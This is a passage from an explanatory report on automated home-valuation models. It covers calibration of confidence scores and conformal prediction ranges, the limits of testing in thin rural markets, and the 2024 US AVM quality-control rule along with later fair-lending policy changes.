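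Appraisers don't record a home's condition and construction quality very consistently. In Eriksen and colleagues' study, two appraisers gave the same unaltered home the same condition grade only 55.9% of the time, and the same construction-quality grade 60.1% of the time. The researchers attribute many of the differences to confusion about what the grades mean. Clearer definitions might therefore improve the information from a visit, whether an appraiser or a model uses it.

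An appraiser who visits a house still has the same comparable sales to work from. If no house above 300 m² has sold nearby, an appraiser valuing one of 500 m² must also extrapolate, by choosing how much to add for each extra square meter. Experience with similar houses elsewhere may help the appraiser choose better than a model. But the less the local sales constrain the estimate, the more easily the appraiser can settle on the contract price.

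The anchoring comes from the sales contract, not from the visit, so a lender could in principle keep the visit and withhold the contract price. Grodzicki and colleagues note that US appraisal standards require the appraiser to know that price. Withholding it would therefore require a change in the rules. Williamson and Palim recommend hybrid appraisals, in which someone else inspects the home and the appraiser works from a desk. This reduces the appraiser's contact with the owner, but it prevents anchoring only if the appraiser isn't told the contract price.

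None of these studies compares appraisers and models on the same homes in thin markets when neither has the price. In such a test, appraisers and a model would each value a random sample of rural and unusual homes just before the owners listed them, and researchers would compare both sets of values with the later sale prices. The sample would include homes for which the model returned no value, since those are the ones lenders send to appraisers. A third set of values, from appraisers who had not visited the homes, would separate the benefit of inspection from that of judgment.

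Fannie Mae may already have the data for a first comparison. It could run its AVMs on the 8,533 foreclosed homes, using only sales from before each blind appraisal, and check whether the AVM or the appraiser came closer to the contract price where few homes had sold.

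## Whether stated confidence matches actual error

A lender that uses an AVM has to decide which values to accept and which homes to send to an appraiser. AVM providers have long supplied a confidence score with each value to help with that decision. The score is useful only if values with high scores have small errors. This matters most in thin markets, where a lender has little other evidence.

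### How models express confidence

Providers have used very different confidence scales. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of three providers that return "92", "B" and "High" for the same home. Some scales have a stated meaning, such as RPR's star ratings. *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?* explains that RPR gives a home two stars if its sale price is expected to be within 25% of the model's value 90% of the time, and one star if the margin is 30%. *Metrics Matter* (Gordon, 2005) warned that some providers based their scores on such things as the number of local sales the model had used, which has no clear link to error.

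The forecast standard deviation (FSD) is easier to check, since about 68% of sale prices should fall within one FSD of the model's value if errors follow a bell curve. Cagan (2006), in *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation*, a patent application, describes how to compute it for any model without knowing how the model works. The provider runs the model on every home that sold during a period of three to six months, hiding each home's own sale price from it. The provider then sorts the homes into groups, possibly thousands of them, with similar locations, prices or comparable-sales evidence. For a group of N homes with percentage errors e₁ to e_N, the formula is:

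FSD = √[(e₁² + … + e_N²) / (N − 1)]

Every home that the model values later gets the FSD of its group. The FSD formula measures errors from zero, not from their average, so it includes bias as well as scatter. In Cagan's example, nine errors are evenly spaced from 6% to 10%. Their standard deviation around their average is 1.4%, but their FSD is 8.6% because the model overvalues every home.

ValueCheck (2020), another provider, values each of a home's comparables from the others, then converts the errors into an FSD for the home itself. This could make a model overconfident about an unusual home. The model may value ten ordinary houses accurately from one another, which would suggest a low FSD even if the home being valued is twice as large as any of them. The conversion step could in principle allow for that difference.

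The newest measure is the Common Confidence Score, which MISMO published in August 2025 and made final in April 2026. It is the estimated probability that a valuation is within 10% of the home's true market value, so a score of 85% means an 85% chance (example from Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity*, 2026). An and Gao's earlier patent, *Collateral valuation confidence scoring system* (2010), describes a score that could be the probability that the error lies within a set percentage. MISMO lists six companies that have implemented the common score, including Clear Capital, Cotality and Veros.

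Each developer still produces its own scores, so two scores of 85% mean the same thing but may not be equally reliable. The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) points out that the standard does not change any model's accuracy and cannot supply the missing sales data in a thin market.

If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an FSD of s percent means the probability of an error of at most 10 percent is 2Φ(10/s) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this probability with two older scales. HouseCanary's *How are Confidence Scores and forecast standard deviation values related* describes a score of one minus the FSD, and the last column uses the cutoffs that Gordon gave for Freddie Mac's model in 2005.

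| FSD | 100 minus FSD | Freddie Mac band, 2005 | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | High | 95% |
| 7% | 93 | High | 85% |
| 13% | 87 | High | 56% |
| 20% | 80 | Medium | 38% |
| 30% | 70 | Low | 26% |

A lender could easily read too much confidence into the older scales. On the subtraction scale, a score of 80 means that the model will probably miss by more than 10%. Freddie Mac's top band included values with little more than an even chance of being within 10%.

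### What would show a score to be wrong

Testing a confidence score takes many valuations with similar scores, because even a score of 95% allows for some misses. To test FSDs, Cagan divides each error by its FSD, so an error of 4% with an FSD of 8% becomes 0.5. About 68% of errors should be within one FSD and 95% within two. If only 55% of the homes with an FSD of 8% have errors below 8%, the provider has been overconfident. Cagan suggests that an FSD of 9% or 10% would have been more appropriate, though if the errors follow a bell curve, the correct figure is about 10.6%.

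Gordon also recommends checking ranges of 1.28 and 1.65 FSDs, which should contain 80% and 90% of prices. Checking several ranges helps because real errors often have heavier tails than a bell curve. Suppose 95% of a group's errors have a standard deviation of 6% and the other 5% have one of 40%. The group's FSD is 10.7%, and 89% of prices fall within it, so the FSD looks too large. But about 2% of prices are more than three FSDs away, roughly eight times as many as a bell curve would give.

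Another of Gordon's tests is too easy to pass. It checks whether at least 68% of all "high confidence" values are within 13% of the price, because 13% is the largest FSD in that band. If every home in the band had a stated FSD of 8% but a true FSD of 12%, about 72% of values would still be within 13%, and the model would pass.

The Common Confidence Score refers to market value, but testers have only sale prices to check it against. They can collect the valuations that scored about 85% and see whether 85% of them were within 10% of the sale price. If bargaining and urgency scatter prices by 9%, as in the earlier example, a model that valued every home at exactly its market value would deserve a score of 100%, but only 73% of sale prices would be within 10% of its valuations. A score that passes the test against sale prices therefore understates how often the model is close to market value.

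The score also leaves out the size and direction of the errors. Two homes may each have an 85% chance of being valued to within 10%, but when the model misses that range, it might overvalue one by 12% and the other by 60%, and a lender would lose far more on the second.

### Good averages and local overconfidence

Suppose a provider attaches a 90% range to every value. For 95% of homes the ranges have 92% coverage, meaning that they contain 92% of sale prices. For the other 5%, which are in thin markets, coverage is only 52%. Overall coverage is:

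0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%

Out of 1,000 sales, 76 of the 950 ordinary homes and 24 of the 50 thin-market homes would sell for prices outside their ranges. That is 10% of all sales, so the provider would exactly meet a national target of 90% within range, even though almost half of the thin-market sales would fall outside theirs.

This could happen if the provider gave every home the same range of ±12%. If errors follow a bell curve, those coverage figures imply a typical error of about 6.9% for ordinary homes and 17% for thin-market ones. To cover 90% of homes in both groups, the provider would need ranges of about ±11% and ±28%. Most customers would hardly notice the correction, and a provider looking only at the national figure would see no reason to make it. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) describes the same weakness outside housing,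 where using one width for all cases can make ranges too wide for easy predictions and too narrow for hard ones.

### Ranges from past errors and ranges from the model

An error-based range uses the model's past errors on similar homes, as Cagan's FSD does. A model-based range comes from the model itself. For example, quantile regression can produce a 90% range by estimating the price that 5% of homes with given features would sell below and the price that 5% would sell above. To estimate the upper price, training penalizes a dollar of underestimation 19 times as much as a dollar of overestimation, so about 5% of prices end up above the estimate.

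In *Uncertainty in automated valuation models*, Krause, Martin and Fix (2020) compared the two approaches on a large set of home sales covering a long period. They judged ranges by calibration and by narrowness, since a range wide enough to include every sale price would be useless. Model-based ranges did better except at the highest confidence levels. The size of the difference depended on the type of model and on how the researchers filtered the data and divided it geographically. The exception may arise because a 99% range depends on very rare errors, and a model has few of these to learn from for any one kind of home.

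Model-based ranges can still be overconfident. Bastos and Paquette (2024), in *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, trained boosted trees to predict price quantiles for 8,249 San Francisco homes sold between 2020 and 2023. The model's 90% ranges contained only 78% of new prices, its 80% ranges 66%, and its 70% ranges 56%.

A model's price range can also miss the true price when a home lies outside the data. In the earlier example of a 500 m² home in a city with no sales above 300 m², boosted trees would give that home about the same price range as the largest homes sold there. If that range were $0.9 million to $1.3 million, it would exclude the true price of $1.7 million. A Gaussian process would at least give the home a wider range.

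### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to correct the ranges of any model, without assuming a bell curve. The split version, which is the simplest to run, has four steps:

1. Divide past sales into a training set and a calibration set of, say, 99 sales.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Value the 99 calibration homes and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
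4. For 90% ranges, take the 90th smallest error, q, and give each new home a range from its value minus q to its value plus q.

For n calibration sales and a permitted miss rate of α, q is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 sales and a 10% miss rate, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new home is no different in kind from the calibration homes, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. A poor model produces wide ranges, but their coverage is still correct.

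The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the sales would not change their joint probability. Homes drawn independently from a single population meet this condition, but it may fail for homes from a later market or homes that differ from those that sell.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all homes. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), which applies the method to satellite estimates of neighborhood wealth, states that the guarantee holds on average across neighborhoods, not for each one. The example above, with coverage of 92% and 52%, would satisfy this guarantee.

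A stronger guarantee, of 90% coverage for every possible combination of features, is impossible with useful ranges. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that such ranges would have to be infinitely wide. No calibration set contains sales of every kind of home. If no 500 m² home has sold, the prices of such homes could follow any pattern, and only an unlimited range is certain to contain 90% of them. A provider can guarantee coverage for broad groups that each have enough calibration sales. For narrower groups, the provider has to assume something about how errors vary from one kind of home to another.

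Conformalized quantile regression combines conformal prediction with model-based ranges. Each calibration sale gets a score equal to the distance between its price and the nearest end of the model's range, positive if the price fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. If the range was $200,000 to $260,000, a sale at $270,000 scores +$10,000 and a sale at $250,000 scores −$10,000. If the score at the required rank is +$8,000, every range is extended by $8,000 at both ends, so this one becomes $192,000 to $268,000.

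In San Francisco this correction raised the coverage of the 90% ranges from 78% to 90%, but it also raised their median width from 45% of the sale price to 62%. Bastos and Paquette then divided the test homes into thirds by size and found coverage of 93% for the smallest homes, 92% for the middle third and 85% for the largest. Part of the reason is probably that the correction adds the same number of dollars to every range, which is a smaller percentage of an expensive home's price.

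Coverage was 88% for the oldest third of homes, even though their ranges were the widest of the three age groups. Bastos and Paquette attribute the difficulty to renovations missing from the data, which supports the explanation that the unrecorded condition of homes causes errors.

### The Oslo test

Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of these methods on home sales. They randomly split 26,362 Oslo apartment sales from 2016 and 2017 into three equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The boosted trees they used for the main results valued 71% of the test apartments within 10% of the price. The table shows the four ways they scored calibration errors.

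| Score | What it measures | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Error in kroner | Same width for every home |
| Normalized 1 | Error divided by the model's value | Width proportional to value |
| Normalized 2 | Error divided by the expected error for the home's size and month of sale | Wider where larger errors are likely |
| Quantile | Distance outside a quantile range | Width varies with all features |

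Each score was combined with four calibration methods. The plain method gave every calibration sale equal weight. Another calibrated each of the city's districts separately. A spatial method gave more weight to sales near the home being valued, with the weight falling to half at 800 meters and a sixteenth at 1,600 meters. The last used only sales within one kilometer of the home.

All 16 combinations had overall coverage close to 90%, within the variation expected by chance, but coverage was more even across the city for some than for others. To measure this, the researchers averaged the gaps between actual coverage and 90% across districts, and again across the cells of a finer grid. Coverage was generally least even for the plain method with the standard score, which also had the widest ranges. Its ranges were too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others.

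Conformalized quantile regression was generally the best choice. It had small local coverage gaps even with plain calibration, and local weighting hardly improved it because the quantile models had already learned where prices were hard to predict. Local weighting helped the standard score much more. Calibrating by district gave the most even coverage across districts, but the two distance-based methods did better on the finer grid. Dividing errors by the model's predicted value, as *Normalized nonconformity measures for automated valuation models* had proposed, gave the narrowest ranges, with a median width of about 32% of the price.

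An experiment that kept the real apartments but generated their prices with three patterns of noise helps explain these results. When the noise was the same everywhere, plain calibration was sufficient. When it varied rapidly across the city, the distance-based methods gave clearly more even results on the fine grid than plain calibration did.

Local calibration is easy in Oslo. The average apartment in the data had about 2,700 homes in the eight 250-meter squares around its own, and the one-kilometer search almost always found calibration sales. The data contained no houses. Because the split was random, the test could not show what happens when prices change after calibration, which the researchers left for later work.

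### Why local calibration runs short of data

A rural district may have only a few sales to calibrate with. With eight sales, the formula for a 90% range requires the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the range has no limit. With nine, it uses the largest error, so one unusual sale can determine the range for every home in the district. Coverage is still 90% on average over many possible sets of nine sales, but a provider has only one set. The table shows how much coverage with a single set can differ from 90%, using the beta distribution that applies to exchangeable sales.

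| Calibration sales | Middle 80% of outcomes for actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 9 | 77% to 99% |
| 99 | 86% to 94% |
| 999 | 89% to 91% |

A national or city-wide calibration is most likely to be wrong in districts with few sales, because their homes and markets differ from those that dominate the data. A provider must therefore calibrate its stated confidence for these districts using either errors from dissimilar places or too few local errors.

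*Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market* (Hjort, Williams and Pensar, 2024) tested a compromise on 84,975 Norwegian sales from 2015. The sales came from 286 municipalities, of which 167 had fewer than 100 sales and Oslo had 18,028. Half of all sales were available for calibration, so a municipality with 40 sales had about 20. The study pooled municipalities where the model's errors had similar distributions, rather than neighboring ones. Two distant university towns, for example, could share their calibration sales.

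Pooling makes each range more stable but can bias its coverage. Suppose that, for every size of error, the share of homes with smaller errors differs by at most five percentage points between any two municipalities in a cluster. The expected coverage of a 90% range is then at least 85% in each municipality.

Calibrating by cluster gave smaller average coverage gaps than a single national calibration or separate local ones when the number of clusters was suitable, usually between 10 and 20. The municipalities with the fewest sales benefited most. Clustering by error did better than clustering by location, except with quantile ranges, where the difference was slight. In the largest cities, separate local calibration was a little more consistent.

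Even so, the average gap per municipality stayed above eight percentage points. Much of this may be chance, because a municipality with 40 sales has only about ten test sales. Even ranges with a true coverage of 90% would show an average gap of about seven points on samples of ten. The results therefore support clustering over the alternatives, but they are a poor guide to how well it works in any one small municipality.

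Clustering is also limited by sparse data, because the method groups municipalities by how their errors are distributed, and each distribution has to be estimated from the municipality's own few sales. The researchers used the national calibration for municipalities with fewer than ten sales, where it is hardest to tell whether that calibration applies.

### When prices move or the homes differ

*Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models* (Bellotti, 2017) is one of the few studies to test price ranges on later sales. Bellotti trained and calibrated a comparable-sales model on 302,978 London sales from 2013 and tested it on about 22,000 from April 2014. The three-month gap matched the delay before sales appear in public records. Because prices were rising quickly, Bellotti extended the ranges to allow for any increase between zero and 7.6% during the gap. The 90% ranges covered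 90.6% of prices with this allowance and 88.8% without it. The shortfall from 90% is too large to be chance in a test of that size.

That shortfall is small mainly because the ranges were so wide. The data did not include floor area or the number of rooms, and the median range was almost as wide as the price itself. One house that sold for £337,500 had a range of £190,921 to £347,183. When ranges are this wide, a price change of a few percent moves few homes out of them. A more accurate model has narrower ranges, so the same drift moves more homes out. If its errors have a standard deviation of 7%, its 90% range is ±11.5%. When its values are 7.4% too high, as in the earlier example of a forecast that missed a slowdown, that range covers about 72% of sale prices.

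Selecting only some homes can break the coverage guarantee even if prices stay the same. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) describes a test on only the homes for which a random forest predicted high prices. Ordinary conformal ranges missed far more than the intended 10% of these homes' prices, while methods that accounted for the selection controlled the miss rate. A lender that considers only expensive homes, or an investor that considers only apparent bargains, therefore cannot rely on coverage measured over all homes.

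Homes that do not sell raise a similar problem, which recalibrating on sales cannot fix. In the earlier example, where a county's sound and run-down houses had identical records, the model valued every house at $211,200. A range of ±5% around that value includes the true value of a sound house ($220,000) but not that of a run-down one ($160,000). Because sound houses sell more often, the range would cover 85% of the houses that sell but only 70% of all houses in the county.

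## Whether tests and regulations can find failures in thin markets

Suppose 25 homes sell each year in a rural county, and an AVM's true P10 there is 80%. A tester who compares the model's values with one year's prices may not find exactly 20 of the 25 within 10%, because the result depends on which homes happened to sell. For n independent sales and a true share p, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

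With 25 sales, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so a model with a true score of 80% could easily score 68% or 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many sales.

| Sales in the test | Margin around a P10 of 80% | Time needed at 25 sales a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±15.7 points | 1 year |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 4 years |
| 250 | ±5.0 points | 10 years |
| 384 | ±4.0 points | 15 years |
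| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 40 years |

Kennedy (2023), the head of AVMetrics, a company that tests AVMs for lenders, told US regulators that a P10 based on the last six months of sales should be reliable in regions with 200 to 300 sales in that period. The county in the example has 12 or 13 sales in six months.

The formula also understates the margin, because it treats each sale as independent evidence. If the model's estimate of that year's local price change is wrong, many of its valuations will be wrong together. With a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes, 25 sales provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the margin grows to 23 points.

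### What a small sample can detect

Suppose a lender stops using the model in any county where fewer than 17 of 25 valuations are within 10% of the sale price. By chance, it would wrongly reject about 5% of counties where the true P10 is 80%. It would catch 73% of counties where the true P10 is 60%, but only 32% of those where it is 70%.

Suppose the lender has 400 such counties, and the true P10 is 70% in 20 of them and 80% in the rest. The test would correctly reject six or seven of the 20 weak counties and wrongly reject about 18 of the others. Most rejections would therefore be mistakes, and most of the weak counties would pass.

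A tester can learn more from the same sales by using the size of each error, since P10 counts an 11% miss the same as a 60% miss. If errors follow a bell curve, a test on the squared errors would catch about 48% of the counties at 70%, with the same rate of false alarms. But real errors have heavier tails, so a single odd sale could make a good model fail the test.

The usual remedy is to pool sales across years or areas. Fifteen years of sales would give the county a margin of 4 points, but few models stay the same that long. Zillow has made several major changes to its algorithm since 2006. A tester could instead run today's model on old sales, giving it only the information available at the time. Zillow follows that rule when it recalculates past estimates. But good results on ten-year-old sales may not apply to today's market, and the developers may have already known those prices when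 they designed the model.

Pooling areas hides differences between them. Sixteen counties with 25 sales each provide 400 sales and a margin of error of just under 4 points. If the true P10 is 85% in twelve of the counties and 65% in the other four, the pooled figure is 80%. A more precise test would increase confidence in that figure without revealing the difference between the counties.

Partial pooling moves each county's result toward the group average. The weight on a county's own result is the variance between counties divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. In this example the variances are 75 and 64 (in squared percentage points), so the weight is 0.54, and a county that scores 60% gets an estimate of about 69%. This prevents many false alarms but makes bad counties look better than they are. The four counties at 65% would have an average estimate of about 72%.

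### How tests flatter models

A test on a large sample can also mislead if it gives the model information that the model will lack in use, most importantly the asking price. The table gives Zillow's July 2025 figures for homes on the market, whose estimates can use listing data, and for off-market homes.

| Area | Median error, listed | Median error, unlisted | Within 10%, listed | Within 10%, unlisted |
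|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 1.23% | 4.27% | 97.78% | 80.03% |
| United States | 1.83% | 7.01% | 95.39% | 62.71% |
| San Francisco | 3.08% | 7.81% | 89.24% | 59.88% |
| Vermont | 2.43% | 12.03% | 92.45% | 44.04% |

Asking prices hide most of the difference in error between easy and hard markets. For unlisted homes, the median error is almost 8 percentage points higher in Vermont than in Las Vegas, but for listed homes it is only 1.2 points higher. In a test on listed homes, San Francisco would even appear harder to value than Vermont, perhaps because homes there often sell for much more than the asking price.

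To see why this happens, suppose a model's own estimates have a typical error of 7% in a city and 17% in the countryside, and asking prices differ from sale prices by a typical 3% in both. If the errors are independent, the most accurate blend of the two figures weights each by the inverse of its error variance, which gives a typical error of 2.8% in the city and 3.0% in the countryside. In the countryside, 97% of the weight is on the asking price, so the test mostly measures how well sellers price their homes.

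Zillow treats a home as off-market again once it has been listed for a full year, and warns that its estimate may then be far from the asking price. An owner who is refinancing has no asking price, so the column for off-market homes is the better guide for that loan.

Tests also leave out homes that don't sell. In the earlier example, run-down houses were 30% of the county's houses but only 15% of its sales. Testers narrow the sample further by using only arm's-length sales, meaning those between unrelated parties acting freely. Zillow leaves foreclosure resales out of its model because they generally bring much lower prices. That is reasonable for estimating market value, but a lender that forecloses may receive one of those lower prices.

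Accuracy figures also leave out homes for which a model returned no value. Zillow has data on more than 124 million homes and publishes estimates for 116 million. It withholds an estimate if it lacks the data to meet its own accuracy standard, so its accuracy figures may omit the homes that are hardest to value.

Suppose two models receive the same list of 100 rural homes. The first values 95 of them, 67 to within 10% of the price, for a P10 of 71%. The second values 50, 40 of them to within 10%, for a P10 of 80%. The second has the higher P10, but it gives the lender 27 fewer values within 10% of the price, along with 18 fewer outside that range. Which model is more useful depends on whether the lender can recognize the inaccurate values. A tester can compare the models this way only if the results for both cover every home on the list, including those left unvalued.

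### Blind tests and pre-listing tests

AVMetrics runs what it calls blind tests. It collects recent arm's-length sales, removes duplicates and bad addresses, and sends every AVM vendor the same list of homes without the sale prices. The vendors return their values within 48 hours. AVMetrics requires the same input settings for every model, checks that none had access to the sale, and breaks down the results by market, price range and property type. According to Kennedy, each vendor receives between 750,000 and 1.2 million test records a quarter.

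A million records would average more than 300 for each of the roughly 3,100 US counties. But sales are concentrated in cities, so even a test of this size will contain few old farmhouses in any one county. It is more useful for studying a type of home across the whole country.

Even when a tester hides the sale price, the asking price may still be in the vendor's database. Kennedy reports that AVMetrics introduced a method that prevents models from anchoring on the asking price, and that most vendors consider the method fairer. One way to prevent anchoring is to collect the models' values for a large set of homes at regular intervals, before anyone knows which ones will sell. When a home sells, the tester compares the sale price with the last value collected before the listing.

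The delay adds some error because prices may change between the valuation and the sale. The tester can adjust for this with a local price index, but the index is unreliable where few homes sell. Pre-listing tests also use only homes that eventually sell, so they correct for the influence of asking prices but not for differences between homes that sell and homes that don't.

### What the US rule covers

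Six US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adopted a joint rule on AVMs in 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. It implements part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies explain the rule in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

The rule applies to mortgage originators and to secondary market issuers, which turn mortgages into securities. They must have policies and controls for the AVMs they use to determine the value of a borrower's main home. The controls must meet five quality-control factors:

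1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
2. guard against data manipulation;
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest;
4. include tests and reviews of randomly chosen valuations;
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

The first four come from the Dodd-Frank Act, which let the agencies add others. They added the fifth.

The rule covers decisions to make, modify or end a mortgage, and to reduce or suspend a home equity line of credit. It excludes AVMs that lenders use only to monitor existing loans or to check a value someone has already determined. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover every valuation of a borrower's home, but the agencies replied that the law concerns decisions about value and that a wider scope would cost more. The rule also doesn't cover Zillow's public estimates or county tax assessments, because neither is a lender's decision about collateral.

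The rule covers appraisal waivers, but it requires only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to test the models behind them. A lender submits the contract price, or an estimated value for a refinance, and the company uses its own models to help decide whether to accept that figure. Many commenters said lenders could not check those models because the two companies treat their data and testing as proprietary.

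Large model errors would weaken such a check. Suppose a company accepts any figure up to 5% above its model's estimate, and a lender submits one 10% too high. The figure passes if the model overvalues the home by at least 4.8%. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the inflated figure passes 25% of the time when the typical error is 7%, and 39% of the time when it is 17%. Inflated values would therefore pass more often in thin markets unless the company set stricter limits there.

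The agencies left each institution to design its own controls according to its size and the risk of its loans. The five factors set no minimum P10, sample size or hit rate, and do not require institutions to report results separately for rural areas or unusual homes.

The fourth factor, for example, leaves open how the lender draws its sample. A simple random sample of 1,000 valuations, with 5% of them in thin markets, would include about 50 thin-market homes, giving a margin of error of 11 points for their P10. If the lender instead drew 400 homes at random from thin markets and 600 from the rest, the margin would be about 4 points for thin markets and 3 for the rest, at about the same total cost. The lender would also need to use sales of other people's homes, since most borrowers who refinance don't sell soon afterward.

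### Flexible rules or common standards

The agencies considered stricter requirements and rejected them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal agencies propose automated valuation model quality control rule* (2023), they argued that lenders with different businesses may need different controls, and that a more prescriptive rule could restrict how lenders manage risk. They later added that flexible standards could adapt as the technology changes and would keep costs down. Most of the roughly 50 comments on the proposal supported flexibility.

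A bank that makes 30 loans a year with an AVM has too few to learn much from its own results, so small lenders have particular reason to worry about detailed testing requirements. Richard Jones, president of Randall State Bank in Minnesota, supported quality standards for AVMs but raised concerns about requiring small lenders to assess the models for fair lending problems (Inman, *Quality control standards for AVMs may cover discrimination*, 2023).

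Kennedy concluded instead that if few lenders can test a model properly, a rule that leaves the method to them will produce weak tests. Kennedy expected many lenders to do the minimum, because any control, "however flimsy and ineffectual," would be defensible until regulators set a standard. The agencies had estimated 40 hours of work over three years and five hours a year after that. Kennedy estimated that rigorous fair lending tests would take 100 to 400 hours a year.

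Kennedy proposed partly prescriptive rules, with standard reports, a common confidence measure and independent certification. A certifier could limit a model's approval to certain areas, price ranges or property types, or to valuations with a confidence score above a set minimum. That minimum could be higher for riskier uses. A small bank could then choose a certified model instead of running its own tests. The industry has since adopted a Common Confidence Score, but each developer still calculates its own scores.

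AVMetrics sells AVM testing, so it would probably gain business from such requirements. Its argument is still persuasive for thin markets, because a certifier could combine sales from many lenders' areas and test every model on the same homes. But certification by area would face the same shortage of sales as any other test, so a certifier would have to withhold approval in many counties or accept evidence from similar counties.

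Several other commenters recommended a standard-setting organization and an independent testing body. The agencies agreed that these could be useful and left lenders free to work with them, but did not create or require either. Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to the companies that build AVMs, since lenders do not control how the models work. The agencies replied that the law applies to originators and issuers, which can ask vendors for help.

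The public has little evidence on how well lenders now test their models, because US bank examination reports are confidential. In 2023, before the rule took effect, Kennedy, a tester rather than a supervisor, said that many AVM users did not validate their models adequately.

### How a lender could test for discrimination

The nondiscrimination factor does not specify a test. Kennedy recommended an industry task force's method of comparing valuations with market prices to find three kinds of error: outliers, statistical bias and variance. Kennedy considered outliers the most harmful to borrowers and variance the least.

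To apply the method, a lender could sort recent sales by the racial makeup of the neighborhood. For each group it would calculate the average signed error, the spread of the errors, and the share of values that miss the sale price by more than a threshold such as 15%. All three matter because a model can pass one test and fail another. The model in the Urban Institute's study, for example, would have passed a test of average signed error but failed a test of spread.

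The tests for outliers need many sales. The Veros data implied a gap between groups in the rate of large overvaluations in Chicago (5.7% versus 8.5%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like that, a tester would need about 1,300 sales in each group. Few small lenders could reach that number with their own loans, and nobody could reach it in a single thin market.

A lender must also decide whether to control for home values and neighborhood conditions. Controlling for them reduced the gap in Atlanta and Memphis from 21.0 percentage points to 3.5.

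### The change in federal policy

How the law treats a gap in errors depends on which theory of discrimination applies. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as using race to set a value. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Under the usual test, a lender can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but may still lose if a less harmful alternative would serve that need as well. In the San Antonio study, two models had similar accuracy but very different links to neighborhood race and ethnicity, which suggests that such alternatives can exist.

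The fifth factor refers to "applicable" laws, so its effect can change even if the AVM rule does not. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to move away from disparate impact. That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its fair lending handbook, according to Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*.

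The largest change for mortgage lenders came on April 22, 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

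The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organizations sued in May, arguing that the act itself permits disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the court to block the change in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21. The parties will file their last briefs in January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgage lending, and leave the question to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed a related change to its rules for recipients of federal funds, following a Justice Department rule of December 2025. HUD argued that disparate-impact liability imposes the cost of investigating unintended outcomes and pushes organizations to take race into account.

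Withdrawing HUD's regulations would not end disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, because court decisions recognize it independently of the regulations, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains. Many state laws also allow disparate-impact claims, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized* (2026). In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance, which NFHA (2026) welcomed, saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending. State attorneys general can also enforce the AVM rule.

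A lender therefore still has legal reasons to test for unequal errors, but federal supervisors are less likely to ask for the results. A model that ignores race and treats every home alike would probably pass a standard limited to intent, however unequal its errors. The first factor could still matter, because a lender cannot have a high level of confidence in estimates that are off by an average of 36% in some neighborhoods, regardless of the residents' race.

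The AVM rule appears unchanged. Representative Andrew Clyde introduced a resolution in February 2025 to cancel the Federal Reserve's part of it, but congress.wiki lists no progress since. An executive order of March 13, 2026, however, directed banking regulators to modernize appraisal rules, for example by expanding the use of alternative valuation models and reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk loans, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

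In response, three banking groups asked regulators in August to exempt home loans below $625,000 from appraisals, up from $400,000, and to let banks use automated tools as their main review of collateral without prior approval (*ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A coalition of appraisers answered that any increase should require evidence that it would not create unacceptable risks. In its letter, on the Appraisal Institute website, the coalition favors decisions based on the property, the loan, the market and the available data.

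Loan size is a poor guide to how well a model can value a home, so appraisers' criticism of a dollar limit is sound, even though they would lose work if the limit rose. A $150,000 loan on a remote farmhouse is already below the limit, while a $500,000 loan on a suburban house with dozens of close comparables is above it.

### European and UK limits

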